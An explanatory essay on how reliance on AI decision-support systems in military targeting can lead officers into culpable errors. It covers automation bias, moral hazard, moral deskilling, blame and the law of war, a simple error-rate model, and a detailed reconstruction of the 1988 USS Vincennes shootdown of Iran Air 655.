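# How reliance on AI in military decisions can lead people into errors they are responsible for

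## Recommendations, approvals and the conditions for blame

Armed forces use software to find, rank and recommend targets, while a person approves the attack and answers for it. Software that analyses information and recommends or ranks options, but leaves the decision to a person, is called a *decision-support system*. One worry about these systems is that nobody may deserve the blame when an attack kills the wrong people. Another, which C. Anthony Pfaff of the US Army War College put forward in 2020, is that relying heavily on them makes people more likely to commit wrongs that are their own fault.

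In a hypothetical case, a system marks the driver of a white van as an enemy courier and recommends an attack. A captain has a few minutes to decide. The summary on her screen shows a high score, and she approves the attack without opening a photograph, further down in the same file, of the van delivering bread to a clinic. A missile hits the van, and the driver is later found to have been a baker's employee with no part in the war.

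The captain meant no harm to civilians and did not write the software, but she had the photograph, and it was her job to look at it. Whether she is to blame depends on facts missing from the story: how long she really had, what her superiors had told her about the system's mistakes, and whether she could practically have refused. The larger question is whether such systems lead well-meaning people to make avoidable errors like hers more often than they would unaided.

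### From sensor to strike

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional story by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm in war, follows one target in detail through the steps from finding it to hitting it. By the time the target reaches the captain, software has already shaped most of what she can know about it. Because the story is fictional and comes from critics of military AI, it can show how mistakes enter the process but not how often they do. Airwars says that advanced militaries already use the technology in the story.

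An army's algorithms scan satellite images and flag twelve sites of unusual activity in a month, among them a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. The army puts the centre under surveillance and tracks every phone that enters it. Someone sends a text message from one of these phones, and software translates part of it as "launching soon". The analyst on duty does not speak the dialect, the human translator is unavailable, and the phrase triggers an emergency procedure.

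The system then matches the phone to a thirty-year-old man, Christo, and rates the likelihood that he belongs to the opposing army at seven out of ten, the threshold for classifying him as a member. The analyst has three minutes to confirm or reject the rating. The score is based on some social media posts, six calls to soldiers in a fortnight, three trips near a base, and the fact that about 30 percent of his Facebook contacts serve in that army. The analyst looks at only some of this evidence before confirming the rating. The system generates a report for the commander, who quickly approves it and sends a drone to watch the site. The drone's software labels the people loading the trucks as males of military age, and the analyst recommends a strike before the convoy can leave.

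In a planned attack, a military lawyer normally reviews the target before the commander approves it. The lawyer checks that the target is lawful, that the law permits the expected harm to civilians, and that the attack fits the rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may use force. Urgent attacks leave less time for this review. The lawyer and the commander can also judge only the file they are given, and each person in the chain receives a conclusion with little of the material behind it. Several people may have handled Christo's case without any of them being able to read the original text message. Much of their agreement then rests on a single translation, even though it looks like a series of independent checks.

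Software can also catch mistakes. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report of June 2026, several targeting experts hope that better-connected systems will automatically compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. Such a check might have shown the captain the clinic.

### Who picks the target

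The captain's system only made a recommendation. The Pentagon defines an *autonomous weapon* as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an ..." (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023).

This distinction depends on who picks the target more than on whether AI is involved. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that a person flying a drone by remote control may make every targeting decision, and that some autonomous weapons use no AI at all. Someone who switches on an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit, or when or where, whereas the captain knew which van she was approving as a target.

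The line gets harder to draw when people choose a group or a type of target. In September 2026 the 128 states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty restricting indiscriminate or excessively cruel weapons, agreed on a non-binding text about autonomous weapons, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Before they adopted it, the chair of the talks stated for the record, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, the understanding that people planning an attack have chosen the targets if they have themselves picked out a particular formation. Under the same understanding, a weapon can still count as autonomous if the planners have named only a class of objects and the system determines which of them to hit.

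Having to approve an attack is also different from being able to stop one. A person *in the loop* must approve an attack before the weapon fires, while a person *on the loop* supervises a weapon that will fire unless she intervenes. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches the first arrangement to what the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous weapons and the second to its "operator-supervised" weapons, which the Pentagon counts as autonomous even though the operator can override them. If the captain's attention wanders for a minute, the van won't be hit if the attack needs her approval, but the missile may already be on its way if she has only a veto.

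Whether an operator must approve each strike or only supervises the system depends on orders as much as on engineering. The American arms company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each target, according to Just Security. Horowitz (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Pentagon officials and others often cite a human-in-the-loop requirement that does not exist in American policy. The policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase with no agreed definition. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envisage "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", although an official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational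 decisions.

Requiring approval seems safer than allowing a veto, but only if the approver does some checking. If an officer accepts every recommendation, her army will hit the same people that an autonomous weapon running the same software would have hit. The main difference is that an officer can now be blamed. The Pentagon's categories are of limited help with this problem because they classify weapons, and Just Security observes that AI already advises on steps that come well before anyone aims one.

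### Following the machine

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated cue, or on the absence of one, instead of checking available evidence that contradicts it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) illustrates the two kinds of mistake it produces with examples from aviation. A *commission error* is following a wrong cue, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because he follows a faulty automated checklist. An *omission error* is failing to act when the system gives no cue, as when an aircraft drifts from its altitude under autopilot, no alert sounds, and the pilot fails to correct the drift although the altimeter shows it. The captain's mistake was a commission error. An officer who never looks for a school next to a target because the system has not marked one makes an omission error.

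Researchers suggest that people may follow the cue to save themselves the effort of looking, or because they trust the system more than its performance warrants. Jovchevski and colleagues build on these explanations to distinguish weak automation bias, in which people follow the cue without looking at readily available contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they see that evidence and follow the cue anyway. The captain showed the weak form because she never opened the photograph. If she had studied it, thought the van looked harmless, and approved because the system is usually right, she would have shown the strong form.

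Jovchevski and colleagues argue that whether the strong form is a bias depends on whether a person's trust fits what the system can do in the case at hand, however unsure of himself the person feels. They accept that deferring to a system with a better record than one's own can be rational when the system reliably and significantly outperforms people on tasks that people cannot verify. But they imagine a loan officer who thinks that an applicant with irregular income is probably creditworthy. He has a specific reason to doubt the scoring system here, because he knows that its data contain too few such people, yet he defers to the system because it has generally worked well for him.

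In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in samples. In 38 of 560 estimates made with AI assistance, an expert abandoned a correct first estimate to follow wrong advice. This is good evidence that people override their own sound judgments, but weaker evidence that they were foolish to do so, because in 29 other cases switching to the AI's answer improved accuracy. An expert who never switched would have lost those gains.

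Many bad decisions made with software fall outside both forms, which require contrary evidence that the person can recognise with the expertise the role demands and without unreasonable burden. A captain with ten seconds per target does not meet that test. Jovchevski and colleagues regard killings under such conditions as wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system, which suggests that much of the blame belongs to whoever set the pace. They also exclude people who defer to the software to protect themselves. In a survey they mention of Canadian judges and lawyers, many respondents preferred to use risk-assessment software that they did not consider particularly reliable, because it reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. An officer could approve a target for the same reason, without overestimating the system's reliability.

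Bias also tends to increase when software recommends a specific action instead of only supporting the analysis, and a named target with an approve button is a highly specific recommendation.

People can also rely on a system too little. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to discount a system's advice, often after seeing it make mistakes, even when it does better than human judgment. If software correctly flags a building as a clinic, and an officer ignores the flag because last week's flags were wrong, civilians can die as a result. To show that reliance causes wrongful killings, one therefore has to compare the cases where it went badly with what the same people would have done without the system.

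### When the error is someone's fault

Philosophers since Aristotle have usually held that a person is to blame for what happened only if she had enough control over it and either knew, or could reasonably have known, what she was doing. Control and knowledge both come in degrees, and more than one person can share the blame for the same death.

The knowledge condition is the hardest to apply here. The captain did not know that the driver was a civilian, but ignorance excuses only people who are not at fault for being ignorant. Jovchevski and colleagues apply this reasoning to weak automation bias, which they treat as culpable negligence when the stakes are high, because the operator had access to the evidence and a duty to take care. In the strong form, the operator cannot excuse herself by saying that she never saw the evidence. On their account, her failure is that she handed over a judgment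 she had a duty to make.

Small changes to the captain's case lead to different verdicts. If she had ten minutes and the authority to refuse, but did not open the file, she committed a *culpable error*, one that she had enough control and knowledge to avoid. If she read everything and the enemy had planted convincing false evidence, her error is *excusable*. If neither she nor her commanders nor the developers had the control and knowledge that blame requires, the wrongful death falls into a *responsibility gap*. If she had ten seconds and no real power to refuse, but an inquiry blames her anyway, she is a *moral crumple zone*, M. C. Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a failure over which he or she had little control. Blaming her may hide the fault of other people, such as the commander who allowed ten seconds per target, whereas in a responsibility gap nobody is at fault.

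Under the revised American military doctrine, commanders remain responsible for following the law of war regardless of the automated tool they use, NDTV reports. The doctrine also includes a warning against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. But making commanders answerable for a strike does not give them the time and information they would need to be fairly blamed for it.

Whether an error also breaks the law of war is a separate question. *Distinction* requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives; civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attackers anticipate. The rule of *precautions* requires attackers to take feasible steps to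 spare civilians. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), these steps include doing everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian.

Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) notes that these rules already apply to autonomous weapons, although states have no treaty specifically on them. It also reports that in November 2026 states gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding.

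Faulty software can lead people to break any of the three rules. If a system labels a baker's driver a courier, attackers may fail to distinguish a civilian from a combatant. If it misses the family next door, their estimate of civilian harm will be too low. A civilian death does not by itself prove a breach, because the law judges attackers on what they knew and could feasibly have found out at the time. The captain may be at fault on precautions, because she could have verified the target by scrolling down.

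## The argument that reliance prepares people for moral failure

Pfaff (2020) believes that the United States has little choice but to develop military AI, and he does not think the technology is evil in itself, but he worries about its effect on the people who use it. In *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies*, he calls for oversight to keep dependence on such systems from leading people into "moral failures they may otherwise not make". He is writing there about political leaders, who may find it easier to order strikes when none of their own soldiers are at risk, but the phrase also applies to the captain who approved the attack on the baker's van.

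### Taking a judgment for a fact

Pfaff's argument starts from the difference between a rifle, which carries out a decision that someone has already made, and an AI system, which takes over part of the deciding. He expects people to depend on such systems more as they improve. The systems will sometimes be wrong even when they work as their makers intended, and their users cannot always find out why they gave a particular answer.

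A careful user would treat each answer from an AI system as an opinion. Pfaff thinks that people often mistake the system's judgment for a fact, and he interprets the 1988 shootdown of Iran Air 655 this way. Complicated software is hard to question, and combat puts people under pressure to act. Trusting the machine can also relieve them of some of the responsibility. So people who could stop a wrongful attack will often let it go ahead. If they had good evidence against the attack and time to examine that evidence, they are responsible for the wrong, though they might have avoided it without the machine.

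The claim that people trust these systems too much is the step in the argument that most needs evidence. Pfaff cites a Korean study of what leads people to adopt military decision-support systems, which found that institutional pressure, mature technology and support from top management mattered most and that the quality of the information had no significant effect. But adoption does not establish trust, because an army can adopt software at its generals' insistence while its officers continue to doubt the output. The worry has nevertheless persisted. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, considers the most pressing ethical risk of military AI to be that commanders will use it as a pretext for surrendering their own role.

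Pfaff's best illustration comes from Iraq, where some American units used a decision-support system to choose the safest convoy routes based on reports of attacks and other incidents. The system once recommended a road on which a convoy then came under attack, and American soldiers died. Convoys had previously stopped using the road because it was known as one of the most dangerous in the area, so there were no recent attacks on record and the road looked safe in the data.

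An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that in one month insurgents attack 12 of the 60 convoys on a northern road and 3 of the 60 on a southern road. Commanders then send every convoy south. The next month, insurgents attack 6 of the 120 convoys on the southern road and none on the northern road, because no convoys use it. A system that counts recent attacks will now rank the northern road as safest, although the insurgents may still be waiting there. That ranking is a bad judgment even though the attack counts are correct, because it ignores how many convoys used each road.

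Pfaff's only source for the incident is an interview with an army colonel, and he does not report when it happened or what the planners knew. The story therefore shows how such a mistake can arise, but not whether anyone was to blame. If the planner could easily have looked up the road's old classification, she showed weak automation bias. If the unit that knew the road had gone home and left no record of it, she may have had an excuse, and whoever designed the system or arranged the handover may be at fault.

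### Who gains from taking less care

Pfaff lists automation bias as one of three moral hazards of military AI, along with desensitisation to killing and a lower threshold for using force. By his definition, a *moral hazard* arises when one person takes on more risk because she knows somebody else will bear the burden. He takes the idea from economics and cites a 1963 article by Kenneth Arrow on medical care.

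In a typical example from economics, a woman with theft insurance stops locking her bicycle. She saves some trouble, and the insurer pays if a thief takes it. This works for her only because the insurer cannot see whether she locked the bicycle. If it could, it would refuse to pay for unlocked bicycles, and she would start locking hers again.

Desensitisation does not fit this pattern, because people can become numb without any incentive. Pfaff argues that autonomous weapons distance soldiers from the decision to kill as well as from the killing. He quotes an Air Force lieutenant who reportedly compared drone strikes to a video game, but also a drone operator who was haunted by watching a man bleed to death on his screen. He concludes that people will respond differently.

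The lower threshold for using force fits this argument better. A leader who can send drones in place of soldiers runs less political risk, and foreign civilians bear much of the danger. In his companion article, *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies* (2020), Pfaff adds that leaders may then disregard nonviolent alternatives that would demand more of them. He also suspects the worry is exaggerated. The United States has used more drones, but the conflicts in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia began before it used drones there.

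Automation bias does not require an incentive. A pilot who follows a faulty checklist and shuts down the healthy engine is aboard the aircraft, and the trucks in Iraq carried soldiers from the planners' own side, so both the pilot and the planners had strong reasons to want the right answer. Pfaff, however, writes that people are especially inclined to trust a machine if doing so can absolve them. That incentive is a separate cause of the same behaviour, and an officer may be subject to both.

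The captain's case shows how the incentive might work. She saves a few minutes by leaving the photograph unopened. If her superiors accept "the system recommended it" as an excuse, the driver and his family suffer nearly all the harm from her haste. If they would punish her for a wrongful approval, she shares in the consequences and has a reason to open the file. The moral hazard may then move up to her commander, who gets more strikes by demanding speed while she takes the blame for the mistakes. If she had no real chance to check, taking that blame also makes her a moral crumple zone.

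Economists might prefer to call the harm to the driver an *externality*, meaning harm to someone outside the arrangement. He has no agreement with the captain or her army, so he cannot change the terms as an insurer can. Her army could change them for him, because software can record whether she opened the photograph and for how long, though not whether she thought about it. But the people with access to that record may also want the strikes to go faster.

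Some of the better evidence for the incentive comes from courts. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. According to *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024), this happened even though the information about risk was the same. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging to the judge, who can point to it if things go wrong.

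The finding is consistent with that explanation but does not prove it, since the judges may simply have trusted the recommendation. The incentive is clearer in an example that Jovchevski and colleagues take from American medicine. Doctors who depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, a drug-monitoring system, risk being flagged as overprescribers and even losing their licences, so they may follow the recommendations even if they don't trust the software at all.

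Making people answerable for their decisions does not always make them more careful. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed. The judges may have followed the advice because it was easy to defend in public. An officer who expects an inquiry might follow an AI system's advice for the same reason.

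### Counting wrongful approvals

Suppose that a team without software reviews 50 possible targets in a week and wrongly approves 4 percent of them, which makes two. The army then gives the team a system that recommends 1,000 targets a week, 5 percent of them wrongly. A wrong recommendation leads to a wrongful approval only if the reviewers miss the mistake, so

wrongful approvals = N × e × (1 − c)

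where N is the number of targets reviewed, e is the system's error rate, and c is the *catch rate*, the share of the system's wrong recommendations that the reviewers reject. Here the system makes 50 wrong recommendations. If the reviewers catch 80 percent of them, they wrongly approve 10 targets, and if they catch 20 percent, they wrongly approve 40.

| | Targets reviewed | Wrongful approvals | Wrongful approvals per 100 targets |
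|---|---|---|---|
| Team alone | 50 | 2 | 4 |
| With the system, catching 80% | 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
| With the system, catching 20% | 1,000 | 40 | 4 |

If the team catches 80 percent of errors, its error rate is a quarter of what it was, but it makes five times as many errors because it reviews twenty times as many targets. An army could therefore kill more people by mistake in a week and still truthfully report that its targeting had become more accurate.

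The system leaves the error rate unchanged when e × (1 − c) equals h, the team's error rate without software. The break-even catch rate is therefore 1 − h/e, which here is 1 − 4/5, or 20 percent. If the reviewers catch less than that, each decision is more likely to be wrong than before the system arrived. To keep the total at two errors a week, they would have to catch 48 of the 50 wrong recommendations, or 96 percent. If a system errs no more often than the team did, the break-even rate is zero or below, and the team's error rate will not rise even if nobody checks the recommendations.

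Pfaff's claim is about errors that people would not otherwise have made, which neither the rate nor the total measures directly. The rise from 2 errors to 10 is due to the larger number of targets, since the reviewers are more accurate than before. The rise from 10 to 40 is due to weaker checking. These 30 extra errors matter most to his argument, provided that the reviewers could have caught them.

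The team may not have had time to check each target carefully. If it works 100 hours a week, it can spend two hours on each of 50 targets but only six minutes on each of 1,000. Whoever sends it 1,000 targets has probably also lowered the proportion of errors the team catches, and shares the blame for the errors that follow.

The system can also cause new errors without changing the error rate. Suppose that the team, given enough time, would have wrongly approved 40 of the 1,000 targets without the system, and that it also wrongly approves 40 with the system, but only 10 targets are on both lists. The system has then prevented 30 errors and caused 30 new ones, in cases that the officer would have judged correctly on her own.

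The model's most important omission is the legitimate targets that reviewers wrongly reject. Reviewers could reach a catch rate of 100 percent by rejecting everything, but some of the enemies they spared would later kill people. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90 percent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. So more disagreement with a system does not necessarily mean better checking.

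The formula also counts a strike on one man and a strike on a crowded building as one error each. It leaves out omission errors, such as failing to notice an unmarked school beside a genuine target. And errors could average 40 a week but be concentrated in one disastrous day after a quiet month, if one bad translation makes a whole circle of friends look like a military unit.

### The duty to judge

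An officer can do wrong by following a machine even if she makes few errors overall. Jovchevski and colleagues consider weak automation bias a form of negligence when lives are at stake. The captain who follows the machine without opening the photograph is like a driver who reverses without looking behind her.

Strong automation bias is harder to explain as carelessness, since the officer has looked at the evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues instead begin with why an officer is asked to approve targets at all. Opponents of autonomous weapons often argue that a machine cannot appreciate the worth of a human life, so a person must decide whether to take one. The officer is supposed to be that person. She should be able to justify an attack on a man by what he was doing and who was near him. If she has seen evidence that he is a civilian, and her only answer is that the system is usually right,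 her reason for trusting the system in general does not give her a reason to kill him.

She may still follow the recommendation if she has weighed the evidence and made the decision her own. If she merely defers, Jovchevski and colleagues think the resulting error may be morally worse than the same error by an autonomous weapon that an army had openly authorised to decide. The army that authorised the weapon has at least not pretended that a person was judging each case.

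The problem with this argument is that people often reasonably rely on other people's track records. An officer who trusts an experienced translator has not failed in her duty to judge, even though she could not defend the translation word by word. Suppose that when the captain and her system disagree, the system is right nine times out of ten. If she overrules it whenever they disagree, she will make more mistakes than if she follows it, so it would be odd to say that taking her duty seriously means doing so.

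Jovchevski and colleagues accept deference on tasks that people cannot verify, so the difficult cases are those in which the officer can verify only part of the task. A sensible test is whether the system could have taken account of what she has noticed or been told. If she thinks that a man walks like a civilian, and the system has analysed the same video, its record of accuracy is a good reason to doubt her impression. That record is a much weaker reason to doubt a colleague who tells her that the van delivers bread to a clinic every morning, if the system has no access to that information. Jovchevski and colleagues' loan officer fails this test, because he knew that the scoring system had data on too few applicants like the one in front of him.

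They also argue that deference can damage the person who defers. They imagine a radiologist who judges a lump in a patient's lung to be suspicious because it has irregular edges and the patient has smoked for years. The software classifies it as benign, and he sends the patient home against his own judgment. They concede that he contradicts himself only if he was confident in his diagnosis, since a doctor with little confidence might defer without contradiction. More broadly, they argue that if a hospital or an army demands a long justification for every departure from the software, its staff may gradually stop thinking of themselves as entitled to disagree.

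### Losing the habit of judging

French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, expect a similar decline in moral skill. Following the philosopher Shannon Vallor, they call it *moral deskilling*, in which people lose the ability to make good ethical decisions because they get too little practice. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who thought that people become just by doing just things. It matters to armed forces that train recruits in virtues such as courage and integrity, which French and Lindsay compare to muscles that weaken without exercise. Officers who have left the hard decisions to a machine may feel less able to challenge it, and may cope badly if it becomes unavailable.

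Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, argue that commanders who repeatedly defer to AI may lose *phronesis*, Aristotle's word for the practical wisdom to see what matters in a particular situation, even while the AI makes their decisions more accurate. They worry about the habit of accepting answers without reflection, though they think ignoring useful tools would be imprudent. They warn that commanders may be tempted to take a quick, technically correct answer even if doing so weakens their own judgment in the long run.

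Deskilling would also distort the comparison between people and machines. The break-even catch rate of 20 percent is based on a team that errs on 4 percent of targets without software. If deferring to the system for a few years raises that figure to 5 percent, the break-even rate falls to zero. The system would then look acceptable without any checking, although it is no better than when it arrived. To find out whether the system has reduced errors, an army would have to compare it with the team as it was before the system arrived.

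Moral deskilling is a plausible prediction, but there is little direct evidence for it so far. Jovchevski and colleagues note that researchers have documented the loss of skills through automation in aviation and medicine, but those findings concern professional competence, and the ability to judge whether an attack is excessive may not fade in the same way. Ringquist and Thompson discuss the Israeli military's use of AI in Gaza only as an example of faster decisions, and decline to judge whether the officers involved have lost any moral skill.

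If deskilling does happen, it makes blame harder to assign. An officer who can no longer recognise a doubtful recommendation has less control over the error than she once had, which may partly excuse her. But if she let the skill lapse by approving recommendations without reading them, she is responsible for that habit. If her superiors gave her a job in which she never had to decide anything, much of the responsibility is theirs.

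### The case for calmer machines

The roboticist Ronald Arkin drew the opposite conclusion from human weakness in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. As French and Lindsay describe his argument, Arkin cites surveys in which military personnel admitted to unethical views about obeying the laws of war. He thinks it unrealistic to expect ordinary people to follow those laws in battle, even after training, because fear and rage can overwhelm them. Robots have no such emotions and no instinct for self-preservation, so they can wait to see whether a person is armed before firing. Pfaff adds that, on Arkin's account, robots are also often more aware of the situation.

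In terms of the model, Arkin claims that e can be lower than h. Pfaff partly agrees, since he accepts that machines may behave better than people in some conditions. But Arkin is writing about autonomous weapons, and his argument only partly applies to decision support, because the person who approves a target may be far from the fighting and feel little fear that a machine could remove. Renic, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, quotes the philosopher Günther Anders, who feared that people could become "like screws in a machine", taking part in actions whose effects they cannot see and would not approve of if they could imagine them. An officer who calmly approves a list of names may commit a wrong of this kind.

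French and Lindsay object that a machine without emotions may still have prejudices, because people program it and choose its data. They mention a video-game experiment in which participants had to decide quickly whether to shoot. Participants were more likely to mistake an unarmed man for an armed one if he was Black than if he was white, and Black participants showed a similar bias. The experiment supports Arkin's view of human judgment under pressure, but it also shows what a system might learn from records of human decisions. French and Lindsay conclude only that nobody should assume AI decides better than people, not that it must decide worse.

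To settle the factual part of the dispute, an army could use old cases in which it has since established who the targets were. It would give them to reviewers without software, to the system alone, and to reviewers who use the system. Reviewers using the system would record a judgment before seeing its recommendation, to show how often they abandon a correct answer and how often they correct a wrong one. The army would have to count wrongful rejections as well as wrongful approvals, and give reviewers the same caseload and time limits as in war. If reviewers using the system made fewer errors of both kinds than those without it, Arkin would have the stronger argument about error rates. If they changed correct judgments to wrong ones after seeing the recommendation, that would support Pfaff.

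The army could separate the incentive from the bias by telling some reviewers that following the system would protect them from blame, and others that it would not. If only the first group stopped checking, the cause would be the incentive. To look for deskilling, the army could switch the software off after a year and repeat the test. Real strikes would be much harder to study, because someone would have to visit the site afterwards to find out who died.

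## Iran Air 655 and the Patriot shootdowns

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down the airliner Iran Air 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. Pfaff and others treat this as a case of misplaced trust in a machine. By their account, the ship's computer labelled the airliner an F-14 fighter, and the crew believed it.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found instead that the system had tracked the airliner accurately and that the crew had misread or overlooked its data. Fogarty had the ship's data tapes, which recorded second by second what its sensors had picked up and which buttons many of the operators had pressed. The Patriot missile batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq are better evidence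 for Pfaff, because the Patriot system did misclassify its targets.

### Seven minutes over the Gulf

The Vincennes was one of the first ships to carry Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft at once by radar and guides missiles to them. It had joined the American force in the Gulf in May, during the Iran–Iraq War, and had never been in combat. The crew had reasons to expect an attack. In 1987 an Iraqi jet had mistakenly attacked another American ship, the USS Stark, and commanders had since told captains that they need not wait to be shot at before firing. Intelligence reports warned of trouble around the 4 July holiday, and Iran had just moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas, an airport that its air force shared with airlines. Over the previous month American ships in the Gulf had radioed 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial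 flights.

That morning Iranian gunboats fired on the ship's helicopter. The Vincennes went after them and opened fire at 06:43 Greenwich time. Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 06:47, 27 minutes late. Aegis picked it up almost at once, 47 nautical miles away and 900 feet up. The airliner's transponder, which answers radar queries with an identifying code, was sending 6760 in Mode III, a signal type used by both civilian and military aircraft. An operator marked the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing orders required for everything that took off from Iran. The sailor who supervised identification looked at the airline timetable.

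At 06:49 the crew began to radio warnings, but nobody answered. At 06:50 the identification supervisor announced that he had seen a second code, 1100 in Mode II, a military signal that intelligence reports linked to Iranian F-14s. A colleague then tagged the aircraft as an F-14 on the large screens at the front of the combat centre. Meanwhile one of the ship's guns had jammed. The ship turned sharply at 30 knots to keep the other gun pointed at the gunboats, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks.

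The captain, Will Rogers, had put an experienced officer beside him to oversee the tracking of aircraft. At 06:51 this officer radioed the task-force commander that an F-14 was approaching and that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away. The commander agreed, provided the ship warned the aircraft first. Another officer, who had seen the aircraft slowly climbing, jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", navy shorthand for a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. A minute later the aircraft reached 20 miles, but he held his fire because the ship had detected none of the electronic signals he would have expected from an attacking fighter.

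Around 06:53 a petty officer who relayed tactical information began reporting over the internal circuit that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. According to the tapes, it was climbing steadily through 11,000 feet at about 380 knots. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats and relied on the officer beside him for information about the aircraft. That officer passed on the petty officer's reports as fact. Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05, about three minutes and forty seconds after he learned of a possible threat. The first missile hit the airliner 38 seconds later, at 13,500 feet, while it was still climbing inside its assigned air corridor.

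### Where the F-14 came from

The code 1100 was probably a real signal from a different aircraft. Operators could query transponders with a separate instrument that picked up replies from a set distance. The instrument did not follow the aircraft an operator selected on his console, so he had to adjust the distance by hand. Fogarty found that the supervisor selected flight 655 as it took off and then left the distance unchanged for almost 90 seconds. The instrument therefore kept picking up replies from the airport after the airliner had left. Radio signals traveled unusually far that day because of atmospheric conditions, so a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have sent the code. The main system, which matches each reply to a particular aircraft, recorded only 6760 for the airliner.

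A person, not the computer, decided that the airliner was an F-14. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his review of the inquiry that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could identify an aircraft's type. The ship's automatic rule for marking unknown aircraft as enemies applied only to those flying at 1,150 knots or more, three times as fast as the airliner.

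Pfaff is wrong about where the label came from, but it may still have had the effect he describes. The supervisor made a small commission error when he believed one electronic readout, although his console also displayed the main system's data, which did not contain the military code. His reading then gained more authority than it deserved. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, wrote that entering the aircraft into the system as an F-14 had formed "a positive, authoritative identification". Sailors saw the tag on the large screens beside a track that the radar had measured accurately, with nothing to show that the tag rested on a single momentary signal.

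The screens were unhelpful in other ways. One of them showed the air corridor as a single line, although the corridor was 20 miles wide. Flight 655 was a little over three miles from the centre, well inside the corridor, but Rogers had seen other airliners keep to the middle and thought this one was behaving oddly. The large screens could not show altitude. To find out whether an aircraft was climbing, someone had to read its altitude on a small console display, remember the number, and compare it with a later reading. Crowe, who had tried to follow a partial reconstruction of the incident on a mock-up of Aegis, recommended that the Navy look into showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen.

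The crew also read too much into the airliner's silence. They sent five of their nine warnings on a military emergency frequency, which the task force's briefing said commercial aircraft would not answer. The other four went out on the civilian emergency frequency but did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing. Fogarty thought the pilots of flight 655, busy with their climb and with air traffic control, were probably not listening.

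### The descent that never happened

The false altitude reports are much harder to explain by trust in a machine. The petty officer told everyone on the circuit that the aircraft was losing 1,000 feet per mile, while his display would have shown it climbing. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced that an attack is under way unconsciously bends the evidence to fit. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the petty officer may have read out shrinking distances that his listeners took for altitudes, or confused the two numbers on his display.

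The crew were under enough strain that either explanation is plausible. The officer at the main air-defence console kept pressing the wrong buttons in the firing sequence. A colleague who needed his authorisation pressed a request button more than twenty times before it worked.

Their memories were unreliable too. Several operators later recalled an altitude of about 7,800 feet shortly before or during the attack, when the aircraft was in fact above 11,000. Fogarty traced one of these recollections to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, when it was falling into the sea. Washington received the crew's account before it received the tapes. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe first told the public that the aircraft had been diving, at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, and outside its normal corridor.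 That might have remained the official account if there had been no recordings.

Crist found that the officer beside Rogers could have caught the mistake with a quick look at the console directly in front of him, which would have shown the altitude rising, but that he made no attempt to check. The officer told the inquiry he had realised that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had worked with and considered reliable. Automation bias would have led him to trust the displayed altitude over his colleagues.

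Another American ship, the USS Sides, was about 18 miles away and tracking the same aircraft. Two of its crew judged from the code and altitude that it was a commercial flight. They said they had told an officer, but the officer did not remember it. The ship's captain noted an altitude of 11,000 feet, decided that the aircraft was no threat to him, and turned his attention elsewhere. His task was easier, since he was not fighting gunboats and the airliner was not flying towards his ship. But his judgment suggests that officers could interpret the available data correctly when under less pressure.

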